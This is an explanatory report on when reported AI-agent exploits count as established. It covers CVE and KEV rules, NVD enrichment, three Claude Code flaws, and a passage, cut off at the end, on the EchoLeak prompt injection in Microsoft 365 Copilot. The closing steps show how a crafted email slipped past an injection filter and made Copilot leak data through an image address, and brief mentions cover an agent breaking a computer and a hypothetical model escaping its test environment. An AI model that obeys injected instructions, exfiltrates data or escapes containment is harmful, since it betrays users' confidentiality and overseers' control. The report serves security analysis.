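# When a reported AI-agent exploit counts as established: what CVE records, official advisories, vendor post-mortems and incident trackers can show

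## What a report of an AI-agent exploit claims, and who is in a position to know

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read data and take actions as well as answer questions. For example, Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, works in a developer's terminal, edits files and runs commands. An exploit is a technique an attacker can use to take advantage of a weakness in a product. An agent can appear in a report of an exploit as the product under attack or as the attacker's tool. The reports come from security firms, the companies that make the agents, victims, government agencies and journalists, and these sources differ a good deal in what they were able to see.

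### Basic terms

Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an AI system will read, to make the system follow it as an instruction. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a test in which researchers put such text in an email and got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to disclose sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability by reading data, altering it or putting a system out of service. This definition closely follows the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The programme gives publicly disclosed vulnerabilities standard identifiers. Versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 had such a weakness because they could run code from a project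 folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

A proof of concept is a working demonstration by researchers, without a real victim. To demonstrate the Claude Code flaw, the researchers who found it made the program open the Calculator app on their own machine. Exploitation in the wild means using a flaw against real targets, outside a test or demonstration. An attacker would have exploited the same flaw in the wild by putting a rigged project online and taking over the computers of strangers who opened it.

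An incident is an event that actually affected systems or data, with or without a vulnerability. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to its user's computer that changed the system until the computer stopped working, with no attacker involved. However, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to harm, for instance to health, property or legal rights. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also counts violations of policy. Two databases can therefore record the same facts about an event but differ in whether they classify it as an incident.

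### Six claims in one report

A full report of an exploit can make six claims, and different people can know whether each is true. In the table, "vendor" means the organisation that makes or runs the product. "Indicators of compromise" are traces of an attack, such as file names or server addresses, that others can look for on their own systems.

| Claim | Who could know | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
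| The flaw exists | Finder, vendor | Steps to reproduce it, a patch, a list of affected versions |
| Someone demonstrated it | Finder, or anyone who repeated the test | Test files, recordings, the number of attempts and successes |
| Attackers used it | Victim, vendor, investigator, public authority | Logs, indicators of compromise |
| It did the stated damage | Victim, or an investigator with access to the victim's systems | Records of the data that left or the systems that failed |
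| An AI agent did the stated share of the work | The company that runs the model, or an investigator who recovered the attacker's files | Prompts, outputs and tool calls, with the method of counting |
| A named actor was responsible | Investigator, public authority | Links to servers, accounts or tools from earlier attacks |

A demonstration on a given version shows that the flaw existed in that version, but not whether attackers have used it. Evidence that they have used it does not show how much damage they did, since an intruder may get in and take nothing of value.

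The AI agent's share of the work is especially hard for outsiders to check. A victim's logs record the commands received but usually not whether a person or a model wrote them. The company that runs the model can see prompts and outputs, but only for its own model. There is also no fixed unit for the agent's share, so measuring it by commands, hours or decisions would give different percentages.

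The people who know most about a reported exploit usually have a stake in how it is judged. A security firm gains attention from a serious finding, and a vendor has reasons to attribute the same behaviour to unclear wording. Their accounts still matter, because often nobody else had access. But a patch or a test file is stronger evidence than an assertion from the same source, because other people can examine it.

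These parties also publish in different forms. A primary disclosure is the first account by someone with direct access to the evidence, such as the finder, the victim, the vendor or an investigator. In an official advisory, a vendor or public authority states which products have the problem and what users should do. In a vendor post-mortem, the vendor explains what happened in an incident, why, and what it changed afterwards. A CVE record gives one vulnerability an identifier and a short description. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign identifiers within a stated scope, writes the record. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* page presents as the authoritative source on vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited in the wild.

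News stories, blog summaries and survey papers are secondary reports when their authors had no direct access to the evidence. Incident trackers are also secondary, because they are lists compiled from other people's reports. A tracker can help readers find cases, but it cannot serve as evidence for them.

### From private report to tracker entry

Normally, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor, who checks the report, fixes the flaw and publishes a CVE record and an advisory. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide with agencies in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, describes good practice for vendors. According to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, vendors should tell researchers what a report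 must contain, including any proof of concept and impact assessment they want. The trade outlet TechInformed says the advisory should give affected versions, root cause, severity, exploitation status, indicators of compromise and fixes.

Three flaws in Claude Code went down this path without much drama. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe how they found them at the security firm Check Point. All three depended on settings files that sit inside a project and travel with it when a developer copies the project:

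- Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments. A project could bring its own, and they ran without separate approval once the user had clicked through a general question about trust.
- The consent bypass let a project start external tool servers before the user could answer that question at all.
- The API-key flaw let a project redirect Claude Code's traffic to another server, along with the secret key that gives access to the customer's account.

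The finders' timeline gives these dates:

| Flaw | Private report | Fix | First public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | Advisory, 29 August 2025 |
| Consent bypass | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | CVE-2025-59536, 3 October 2025 |
| API key | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | CVE-2026-21852, 21 January 2026 |

Check Point published its full account on 25 February 2026. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims for the agency, vendor and finder to disclose at the same time, but in this case the vendor published its notices one to six months before Check Point's account.

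None of the three flaws needed prompt injection. Ordinary program code acted on a settings file, and the language model played no part in the failure. By contrast, reliably exploiting another Claude Code flaw, CVE-2025-55284, required untrusted content in the model's context (the text it processes), according to the advisory that the software company GitLab (2025) reproduces. Flaws in ordinary code may well be more common. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records and judged about 1.57% relevant to AI. About two thirds of those were traditional flaws in the software around AI systems.

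Descriptions of the flaw begin to differ with the first advisory, which concerns hooks. According to the text GitLab reproduces, a warning "did not properly document" what clicking "Yes, proceed" would allow, and Anthropic's remedy is a clearer warning. Donenfeld and Vanunu agree with Anthropic on what the program did, but they called it remote code execution, meaning that an attacker can run commands on someone else's computer. The security firm Fluid Attacks (2025) has a copy of the advisory with no CVE number, so someone who searched only by CVE number could miss this flaw.

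The consent bypass does have a record, the CVE Program's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025). It adds the affected versions, a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 and the condition that the user must start Claude Code in an untrusted directory for the attack to work. The record omits the tool-server mechanism and the finders' names, and its field for the origin of the discovery contains only "UNKNOWN". The entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), repeats the description and has no severity assessment of its own.

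Severity is a judgement, and the ratings differed between sources. The record rates the consent bypass "High", but the finders called it "critical". Donenfeld and Vanunu thought the API-key flaw could have a wider impact than the others, because one stolen key may give access to a whole team's shared files. But ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, lists that flaw at 5.3, well below the other two.

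The press was fairly careful. SecurityWeek used the conditional in *Claude Code Flaws Exposed Developer Devices to Silent Hacking*, writing that the flaws "could have allowed" attackers to take control. It left out the CVE numbers, versions and exact dates, and said that fixes came shortly after each report, though they took 36, 19 and 61 days by the finders' dates. The security news site BeyondMachines kept the version numbers but dated the fixes to September, October and January, when entries appeared in public databases. Check Point itself wrote in a shorter summary that stolen keys "posed enterprise-wide risk", which a hurried reader could mistake for a report of an actual theft.

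The OECD's tracker entry, *Critical Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code Expose Developers to Remote Code Execution* (2026), classes the matter as an incident and not merely a hazard, on the ground that the product "directly led to realized harms", namely code execution on users' machines and theft of API keys. That explanation is marked as AI-generated. The only exploitation the entry cites is a demonstration by the researchers, Donenfeld and Vanunu, who name no victim and captured their own key. According to a notice on the page, the information does not represent the OECD's official views.

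### Why AI agents are hard to check from outside

Anyone with the old version of Claude Code could have repeated the Calculator test, because hooks run whenever their condition is met. An exploit that works through the language model is less dependable, because the model's output can vary even on a simple task. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of add-on packages for agents, used a model to classify 200 packages at temperature 0, the setting that should remove randomness, and 11 verdicts still changed between runs. Rewording the prompt changed 18.

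Results seem to vary more on longer tasks. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), each model searched for software flaws twice. Of the confirmed flaws a model found in either run, 35% to 83% appeared in both, depending on the model. Both studies measured analysis, not attacks, so they are only a rough guide to how much an exploit would vary between runs.

Suppose a prompt injection works on one attempt in five and the attempts are independent. Someone who tries it five times will fail every time with probability 0.8⁵, or about one in three. So a few failures are weak evidence against the finder's report, and a single recorded success is weak evidence that the attack works reliably. For this reason, *AgentXploit* (2026), which presents a system for attack-testing agents, expects a repeat test to match success rates, not individual runs.

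A second difficulty is that the system being tested may change. Claude Code is a program with version numbers, but the model behind an agent often runs on the provider's servers. *Agent Skills in the Wild* points out that providers may update a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without changing the version identifier. A researcher who cannot repeat an attack in March may be testing a different model from the one the finder used in January, and has no way to tell. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) says that AI systems lack both reliable versioning and the means to trace a change in behaviour to a particular component.

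Reports often omit even the few details an outsider could record. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers told them that a useful report gives the model, its version, the access channel (website, API or another company's product) and the location. Most of the systems collected only the model's name or left the other details to free text.

Ezell and colleagues argue that to find out why an agent misbehaved, an investigator needs its activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about its tools. Public incident databases usually lack the sensitive parts of this evidence, such as the agent's chain of thought, the working text it produces before it acts. An outsider who sees only that an agent sent a private file to a stranger cannot tell whether the cause was an injected instruction, a misread request or a fault in the surrounding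 code. Even full access does not always settle the cause. After an April 2025 update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes "may have played a part". A year after Ezell and colleagues' paper, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still described incident analysis in AI safety as nascent.

A vendor's silence is also hard to interpret. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. A missing advisory may therefore mean that the finder had nowhere to send the report. A report can also leave out the steps to reproduce an exploit for a legitimate reason. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* withholds its attack details because some of the flaws had no patch yet. Until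 such details are published, readers have to rely largely on the finder's word.

### What "established" means

A claim is established when the evidence, or a party able to know, supports it and no serious objection is unanswered. The term applies only to individual claims, not to a whole case, because the claims in a case rest on different evidence.

The three Claude Code flaws are known to exist and have been demonstrated, since the finders published their tests and Anthropic changed the product in response. It is not established that attackers used them. CISA added the note "Exploitation: none" to the record for the consent bypass, but it did so on 3 October 2025, less than seven hours after the record appeared and almost five months before the finders published their method. OffSeq's *Caught in the Hook*, an aggregator's page with data dated 5 November 2026, still lists that flaw as not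 known to be exploited. This is somewhat reassuring, but it cannot rule out an attack, because the traces might exist only on the laptop of a developer who never noticed anything.

The researchers have solid evidence for three flaws, which the vendor fixed, but that evidence doesn't show that the thefts in the OECD entry happened. Calling the whole case either true or false would therefore mislead. If a victim published logs of an attack, the claims about use and damage would need to be reassessed, but the evidence for the flaws would not change.

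## What CVE records and government catalogues certify

Anthropic fixed both the hooks flaw and the consent bypass in Claude Code, but only the consent bypass has a known CVE record. Not every real flaw therefore gets a CVE number; it depends on which organisation handles the request and what that organisation has to check. The CVE Program sets this out in its CNA Operational Rules, and version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August 2026. Each rule is a MUST, a SHOULD or a MAY, and many of the relevant ones are only SHOULDs. New versions do not apply retroactively, so a record from 2025 follows the rules of that time.

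### Who assigns a number, and on what evidence

The programme had 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Many are vendors that assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products. Others are research firms, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). Organisations called Roots supervise groups of CNAs, and a "CNA of last resort" takes requests that no other CNA covers. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the programme with CISA's funding, is a CNA of last resort.

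Under rule 4.1, a vulnerability can be a condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one, as well as one that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. If an agent forwards private files because a stranger emailed it instructions to do so, a CNA could reasonably call that behaviour a vulnerability because it breaks an obvious policy, even if nobody can identify a faulty line of code.

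Under Rule 4.1.6, by contrast, a CNA should not count a way around an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Some vendors put a filter in front of an agent to catch injected instructions. On a natural reading, a researcher who rewords an injection until the filter misses it has not found a vulnerability in the filter, though the agent behind it may still have one.

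It can also be unclear whether a default setting counts as a vulnerability. CNAs should treat it as one if it leads to surprising or poorly documented security behaviour (4.1.3.2). In its advisory on hooks, Anthropic blamed an unclear warning, which comes close to that wording. But the user had also clicked "Yes, proceed", and CNAs should not count well-documented changes made by an authorised user as vulnerabilities.

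Under rule 4.2.2.1, a CNA should assign a number if it has "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product falls within the CNA's scope. The rules do not define reasonable evidence but leave it to the CNA's judgement, and they do not require the CNA to reproduce the exploit.

According to MITRE (2026), its CNA of last resort assesses "to the extent practical" whether there is reasonable evidence and whether the essential details are public before it publishes a record. The requester has to name the affected product, categorise the flaw and express a good-faith belief that it is unique and valid. MITRE prefers requests from the vendor, but accepts one from a finder if the vendor is unwilling or can't be reached.

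Two CVE records that look alike can rest on quite different evidence. When a vendor assigns a CVE ID to a flaw in its own product, it has looked at its own code and is admitting a fault against its own interest. A record that MITRE published at a stranger's request may rest on little more than a plausible public write-up. It helps to check which CNA wrote a record before relying on it.

A CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should "err on the side of assignment" (4.4.3), so that people have a name for the issue while they argue about it. This makes sense if the programme's purpose is naming, as Jerry Gamblin of the security firm Empirical Security argued at a CVE forum in July 2026. But it means that some records exist because the CNA was unsure.

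### When the vendor says no

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, gets the first opportunity to assign a number (4.2.1). If the flaw is already public, the vendor can't use this to block a record. The steps are as follows:

1. The vendor has 72 hours to respond. It may also have announced in advance that it won't assign.
2. If it refuses or says nothing, a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists.
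3. If the Root decides that one does, it must direct another CNA to assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

If everyone keeps to these limits, a vendor's silence delays the CVE number by about six days. No such time limit applies while a flaw is still private. If the vendor denies that the flaw is a vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute. A vendor may also accept the flaw but not want to number it, which MITRE says is common among vendors with a "bug bar", a level of risk below which they assign no numbers. The finder can then ask a CNA of last resort.

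Under the same rules, other CNAs should agree when a vendor determines that a vulnerability exists (4.1.1), but there is no matching rule for when a vendor denies one. Similarly, a reader can treat a vendor's confirmation as nearly settling whether the flaw exists, but after a denial the answer still depends on the technical evidence.

### Disputed and rejected records

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* describes three states of a CVE entry: reserved, published and rejected. A published record can also carry a "disputed" tag.

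| Status | What has happened | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | A CNA has set the number aside | Nothing yet about the flaw |
| Published | A CNA has added a description and at least one public reference | The CNA thought the evidence reasonable |
| Published and disputed | Someone contests the record, which must explain why | The existence or nature of the flaw needs a closer look |
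| Rejected | The CNA has withdrawn the number, which stays on the list | It depends on the reason given |

A flaw in Ray, a framework for running AI workloads on many machines, is a well-known disputed case. The CVE Board, which governs the programme, discussed permanently disputed records in October 2025, according to its minutes (CVE Board, 2025). Some members suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final ruling. Others preferred to leave both views on the record and let users decide. For now, a reader who finds the "disputed" tag has to weigh the two sides without a final ruling.

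A CNA may reject a published record because there was no vulnerability, because the number was a duplicate, or because the CNA merged two records into one (4.5.3.6). CNAs must also reject numbers they never used. A rejection alone is therefore not enough to show that there was no vulnerability. When a CNA rejects a public record, it must explain why.

CVE-2025-34411 and CVE-2025-34412 show how much the explanation matters. They cover flaws in Convercent, a platform for whistleblowers run by EQS Group. Although these are not AI flaws, they raise a question that affects most AI agents, which is whether a service that runs only on the vendor's computers should get CVE records. Kisaragi (2025), who found the flaws, posted them to the Full Disclosure mailing list on 4 December 2025 in *Multiple Security Misconfigurations and Customer Enumeration Exposure in Convercent Whistleblowing Platform*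 and rated them critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

The security company VulnCheck, acting as CNA, described CVE-2025-34411 as an address that anyone could query without logging in to learn which organisations used the platform. It rated the flaw medium (6.9). The other record concerned inconsistent security settings for session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. NVD's *CVE-2025-34412* (2025) shows that VulnCheck's record was received on 15 December and later rejected because it "identified a vulnerability in a SaaS product that does not require user action". (SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers use over the internet without installing it.) According to the finder, EQS had disputed the records, arguing that customers had no fix to apply.

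Art, a contributor to the same mailing-list thread, objected that leaving both records published with the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" would have been acceptable, and even preferable. The objection is strong because Rule 5.1.11.1 requires that tag when all known affected products are hosted, and the tag would have no purpose if hosted products could not have records. The vendor also has a case, because CNAs have a stronger duty to disclose a flaw when other people need to act on it or assess the risk. But an organisation that relies on its whistleblowing service being discreet might well want to assess the risk from a leak of the customer list.

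The vendor's security chief, Ermini (2026), wrote in the thread in January that Convercent had "not received much love" before EQS bought it at the end of 2024. The stated reason for the rejection refers to "a vulnerability", so the rejection does not mean the flaw was imaginary. Even so, VulDB's *EQS Convercent Whistleblowing Platform up to 2025-12-15 Setting protection mechanism* (2025), an entry in a third-party database, calls the cookie issue "likely a false positive", which would mislead anyone who read only that entry.

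### What a published record leaves out

A CVE record must name at least one product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to at least one public reference (5.1). The CNA can list the product's status as "unknown" instead of "affected" if nobody has investigated it yet. If the cause is still unclear, the CNA can leave it out for now.

A CNA can complete a CVE record without stating whether anyone has used the flaw, who they were or what damage they did. Ray Carney of the security firm Tenable told the July forum that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should fix it first. His claim that a record establishes existence is slightly too strong, given the rule on doubtful cases.

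The reference is usually more informative than the record. CNAs must make sure that a public reference exists by the time they publish a record, and that it supports the record's content (5.3). The reference may be a vendor's advisory or the finder's write-up, so readers can follow the link to see whose evidence the record relies on.

The number of CVE IDs does not measure how serious an attack was. CNAs should give separate numbers to flaws that a vendor can fix separately (rule 4.2.11), so an attack that chains three small flaws may have three records, none of which looks serious. One number may also cover many products that share the same faulty code.

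It can also be hard to tell from a CVE record who found the flaw. CNAs must not credit people or tools in the description (5.2.4), though the record format has an optional field for credits. No standard tag identifies flaws that an AI system found. If a company claims that its agent discovered a hundred vulnerabilities, the CVE records can confirm that the vulnerabilities were assigned numbers, but usually not that the agent found them.

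### Why many AI incidents have no CVE

Under rule 4.2.3, CNAs must not decide whether to assign a CVE number based solely on the type of technology, such as artificial intelligence or cloud services. A vendor therefore can't refuse to assign one merely because the product is a language model. But several other rules exclude events that an ordinary reader would call AI security incidents.

Deliberately malicious code must not count as a vulnerability (4.1.7). If a criminal writes a program that gets its commands from a language model, the program works as its author intended and gets no CVE, however many computers it damages. An add-on package written from scratch to steal an agent's passwords gets no CVE either.

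CNAs may choose whether to assign CVE numbers to products that someone has tampered with (4.1.8). If an intruder slips hostile instructions into an official release of a coding assistant, one CNA may assign a number and another may not. These numbers are useful when they exist, because users need to know which release to remove, but readers can infer almost nothing from a missing number.

CNAs should also leave out products that were never publicly available (4.2.10). AI companies test agents internally before release. If an unreleased model escaped its test environment and caused losses on someone else's servers, the model would not normally qualify for a CVE record, though a flaw in the released software it broke into still could.

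Some incidents may involve no product flaw that could receive a CVE ID. An agent with permission to delete files can misread a request and delete the wrong ones, even though every component worked and nobody gained unauthorised access. A CNA could try to classify this under the second part of the definition, as behaviour that allowed a violation of an unwritten policy, but that would be a stretch if the user had granted the permission. An attacker who uses an ordinary agent to write phishing emails doesn't need a flaw in the agent either.

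Under CVE rule 4.1.13, CNAs may recognise new types of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change, much as they came to treat some old encryption methods as insecure. If a consensus forms around a "vulnerability-like" issue, the CVE programme must consider updating its guidance (rule 4.4.4).

At the October 2025 CVE Board meeting, the board's AI working group described a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products. The draft was meant to clarify when prompt injection and deserialisation flaws deserve a CVE ID. Deserialisation is the step in which a program rebuilds a model from a stored file, and it may run hidden code. The group thought most issues arise in the applications built around models rather than in the models themselves. Members wanted precise guidance on telling a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit, and they had not decided whether to publish a white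 paper or a blog post. Readers can't use a draft at that stage to predict how a given CNA will decide.

The distinction between application and model is still useful. If an email assistant can send data to any web address without asking, the vendor can restrict the addresses, and that fix gives the CVE Numbering Authority something specific to describe. A model's general tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads is harder to assign a CVE because no version fully fixes it. But prompt-injection flaws can receive CVEs, as EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot did.

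Attacks on AI itself, such as manipulating a model's input, make up only about 0.52% (roughly 670) of the CVE records from 2021 to 2025 that Maugeri classified. The method probably missed some, because short CVE descriptions often omit how an attack works. Maugeri recommends repeating the study with full advisories.

Hosted services may account for a larger gap. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that, according to Google's threat researchers, major cloud providers routinely fix AI-discovered flaws directly in their running systems without requesting CVE IDs. Quick fixes benefit customers, but an outsider who later hears of an exploit against such a service may find no record, no affected version and no way to test the old system.

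### The KEV catalogue

CISA's KEV catalogue is meant to list flaws that attackers have exploited. Federal civilian agencies have to fix the listed flaws by set dates, so CISA has reason to be careful about what it adds. It adds a flaw only if the flaw has a CVE ID, there is reliable evidence that attackers have actively exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a vendor update.

CISA defines active exploitation as an actor running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts also count, so a flaw can qualify even if an attacker tries an exploit on a system that turns out not to be vulnerable. A flaw can also qualify if the attack hits a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to be attacked. Scanning for vulnerable systems, security research and proofs of concept do not count.

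A KEV entry is therefore good evidence that somebody tried to use the flaw against a real target or a decoy they mistook for one. It doesn't show whether the attack succeeded or how much it harmed the victim. The Calculator demonstration of the hooks flaw in Claude Code would not have qualified, both because it was research and because the flaw has no known CVE number.

The absence of an entry is much weaker evidence. An incident without a CVE can't enter the catalogue, however good the logs are. If a vendor has already fixed a hosted agent, customers have nothing to install, so the case fits poorly with the criterion of a clear remedy. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker supplies text and the agent then uses its ordinary tools. CISA's criteria don't address whether this counts as running malicious code, so even a well-documented attack might not meet the definition as written.

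### The National Vulnerability Database

The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which lists all CVE records. NIST has traditionally added severity scores and lists of affected products, a process it calls enrichment. This information helps users decide what to patch, and many people treat an NVD page as a second opinion on the CVE record.

Since April 2026 that second opinion has often been missing. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and first-quarter submissions in 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier, according to NIST (2026). The agency enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to flaws listed in the KEV catalogue, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as defined by a presidential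 order, according to CyberScoop. NIST aims to process KEV entries within one business day, MeriTalk (2026) reports.

Every other record still appears in the NVD, but with the label "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Users can email NIST to ask it to analyze a particular record, which it will schedule as resources allow. Records for an agent framework that is popular with start-ups but not with government departments could wait a long time for analysis.

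NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has already given one. The score on an NVD page may therefore be the vendor's, and calling it "the government's rating" in an article would be a mistake. A blank field doesn't mean that NIST examined the flaw and found it harmless. Even before the cut, the NVD never investigated attacks or their damage, so it can't support claims about either.

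### How many flaws attackers use

Most flaws with a CVE are never seen in an attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on 30 September 2026 that it had seen attackers exploit 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed that year, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Monthly disclosures had doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

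These figures depend on what Google can see, so they omit attacks that nobody noticed. They also omit attacks on hosted services without a CVE. Automatic numbering inflates the total somewhat. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026) mentions about 5,000 records for the Linux kernel since January 2025. Google's figures imply roughly 61,000 disclosures in the first eight months of 2026. Even if all 5,000 kernel records fell in those months, excluding them would raise the share only to about 0.25%.

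In AI-related software, the team tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them from 2026. About half of the 2026 group were in frameworks that coordinate agents, such as Flowise and Langflow. Only a handful of the flaws in AI software have confirmed exploitation in the wild. Help Net Security names three:

- CVE-2026-42271 in LiteLLM, a gateway to language models, lets an attacker take over the host machine and steal API keys.
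- CVE-2026-5027 and CVE-2025-3248, both in Langflow, let attackers write files to the host or run code remotely.

A handful is about what the general rate would predict, since 0.23% of 1,500 flaws is three or four. The numbers are too small to show whether attackers favour AI software or avoid it. Google had also not yet seen a zero-day attack on AI infrastructure, meaning one that begins before the flaw is publicly known, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

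Given this low rate, a report that a new agent flaw is "under attack" is probably wrong, or at least premature, if its only proof is a CVE number. Logs from a victim or a KEV entry should make the claim much more credible. But exploitation can begin soon after disclosure. After an AI research agent found CVE-2026-1731 in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, and five more followed within a week.

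### False reports written with AI

Language models have made it easy to write a convincing vulnerability report. On 30 July 2026 the CVE Program held an online forum on AI-enabled discovery, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. The forum notes (CVE Program, 2026) include survey answers from people who check reports for a living. Some said the volume of reports had grown tenfold or more. Respondents also complained of duplicates, false positives and long submissions that claimed a vulnerability without demonstrating any effect on security.

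Erick Galinkin of the chip maker Nvidia said that AI-assisted reports range from useful findings to ones with fabricated evidence, and that models tend to inflate severity when simply asked for a score. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described reports that cite files and functions the project doesn't contain. His team is building a tool, MINT, that checks whether the cited items exist before a volunteer reviews the report. Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom described a more burdensome kind of duplicate, in which an organisation finds a flaw itself and then receives the same finding from outside months later.

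The survey answers come from people who chose to attend, and the organisers treated the polling as a beta test. The notes contain no count of false reports. A minority of respondents had noticed no meaningful change, and some said that recent reports were better, with more usable proofs of concept. Others found that obviously bad reports were giving way to polished ones that were still wrong. That last observation matters most to readers, because good English and a tidy structure used to be a rough sign that someone had done the work.

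Ben Edwards, also of Empirical Security, noted that findings still have to pass human review before publication, so a false report doesn't automatically become a false record. But Daniel Larson of CISA said that CNAs of last resort may have to decide on incomplete technical information, and that overloaded vendors may struggle to check a finding in time. Given these problems, the 72-hour limits and the instruction to assign a number when in doubt, some weak claims seem likely to get through. MITRE plans tools for the second half of 2026 to help sort claims. Meanwhile, a new record from a CNA of last resort, with no word from the vendor, deserves some caution.

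AI laboratories are becoming large producers of vulnerability reports. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads CISA's vulnerability coordination branch, said that AI companies should be better represented in the CVE Program. The programme's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets them join as CNAs for flaws that their models find in other people's products. The pilot will run for six months, after which the programme will review it and may change, extend or end it.

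The pilot requires more than the ordinary rules do. A participating laboratory must provide reproducible evidence, have a human validate the finding, identify the product by a repository or download, and check for duplicates. It may not assign CVE IDs to flaws in products whose vendor is already a CNA. It must contact other vendors first, and can publish a record itself after 72 hours if no other CNA has. It should also propose a fix where feasible.

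Reproducible evidence is a clear improvement on "reasonable" evidence, because a second person can test it. Under the pilot, laboratories also should not assign a number if untrusted input can reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has little relevance to real-world security. This condition is more debatable. It would keep out many theoretical findings, but it could also keep out flaws like the disputed one in Ray, where the vendor and its users had different ideas about how people would install the product.

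The stricter standard applies only to participating laboratories. Someone who sends MITRE a vulnerability report written by a chatbot still needs only to identify the product, categorise the flaw and express a good-faith belief that it is real.

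## EchoLeak: a confirmed flaw with no known victim

CVE-2025-32711 is one of the stronger CVE records because Microsoft assigned it to a flaw in its own product. The flaw, which its finders named EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's email, files and chats. An outsider could send an employee an email that made Copilot pass private data to the outsider's server. Microsoft and the finders agree that this was possible, but neither has reported it happening to a real customer.

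### From private report to disclosure

Aim Labs, the research arm of the start-up Aim Security, spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told a Fortune reporter who saw the research early that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further security problems around the flaw in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Gruss thought five months was very long for such a fix and attributed the delay partly to how new the problem was.

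Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April, according to the copy of the record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database (*CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study of the flaw, dates the fix on Microsoft's servers to May. The advisory, the CVE record and Aim's research all appeared on 11 June.

Aim released the research "in concert with the launch" of a product, according to its Business Wire press release. That commercial interest is a reason to read Aim's superlatives with care, but not to doubt the technical details, which Microsoft was able to check.

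### How the attack worked

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation: when an employee asks a question, it searches the company's data for relevant passages and puts them in the model's context. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains the attack for Aim Labs. In outline, it went like this:

1. The attacker sends an email with instructions that seem to be meant for the employee and never mention AI. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection lets it through.
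2. The employee later asks Copilot about a topic that the email covers, and Copilot retrieves the email. To make this likelier, Aim wrote one long email with sections on onboarding, leave and other staff matters, and repeated the instructions in each.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its context and adds it to the end of a web address.
4. Copilot's answer includes an image at that address. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but it missed a format that puts the address on a separate line.
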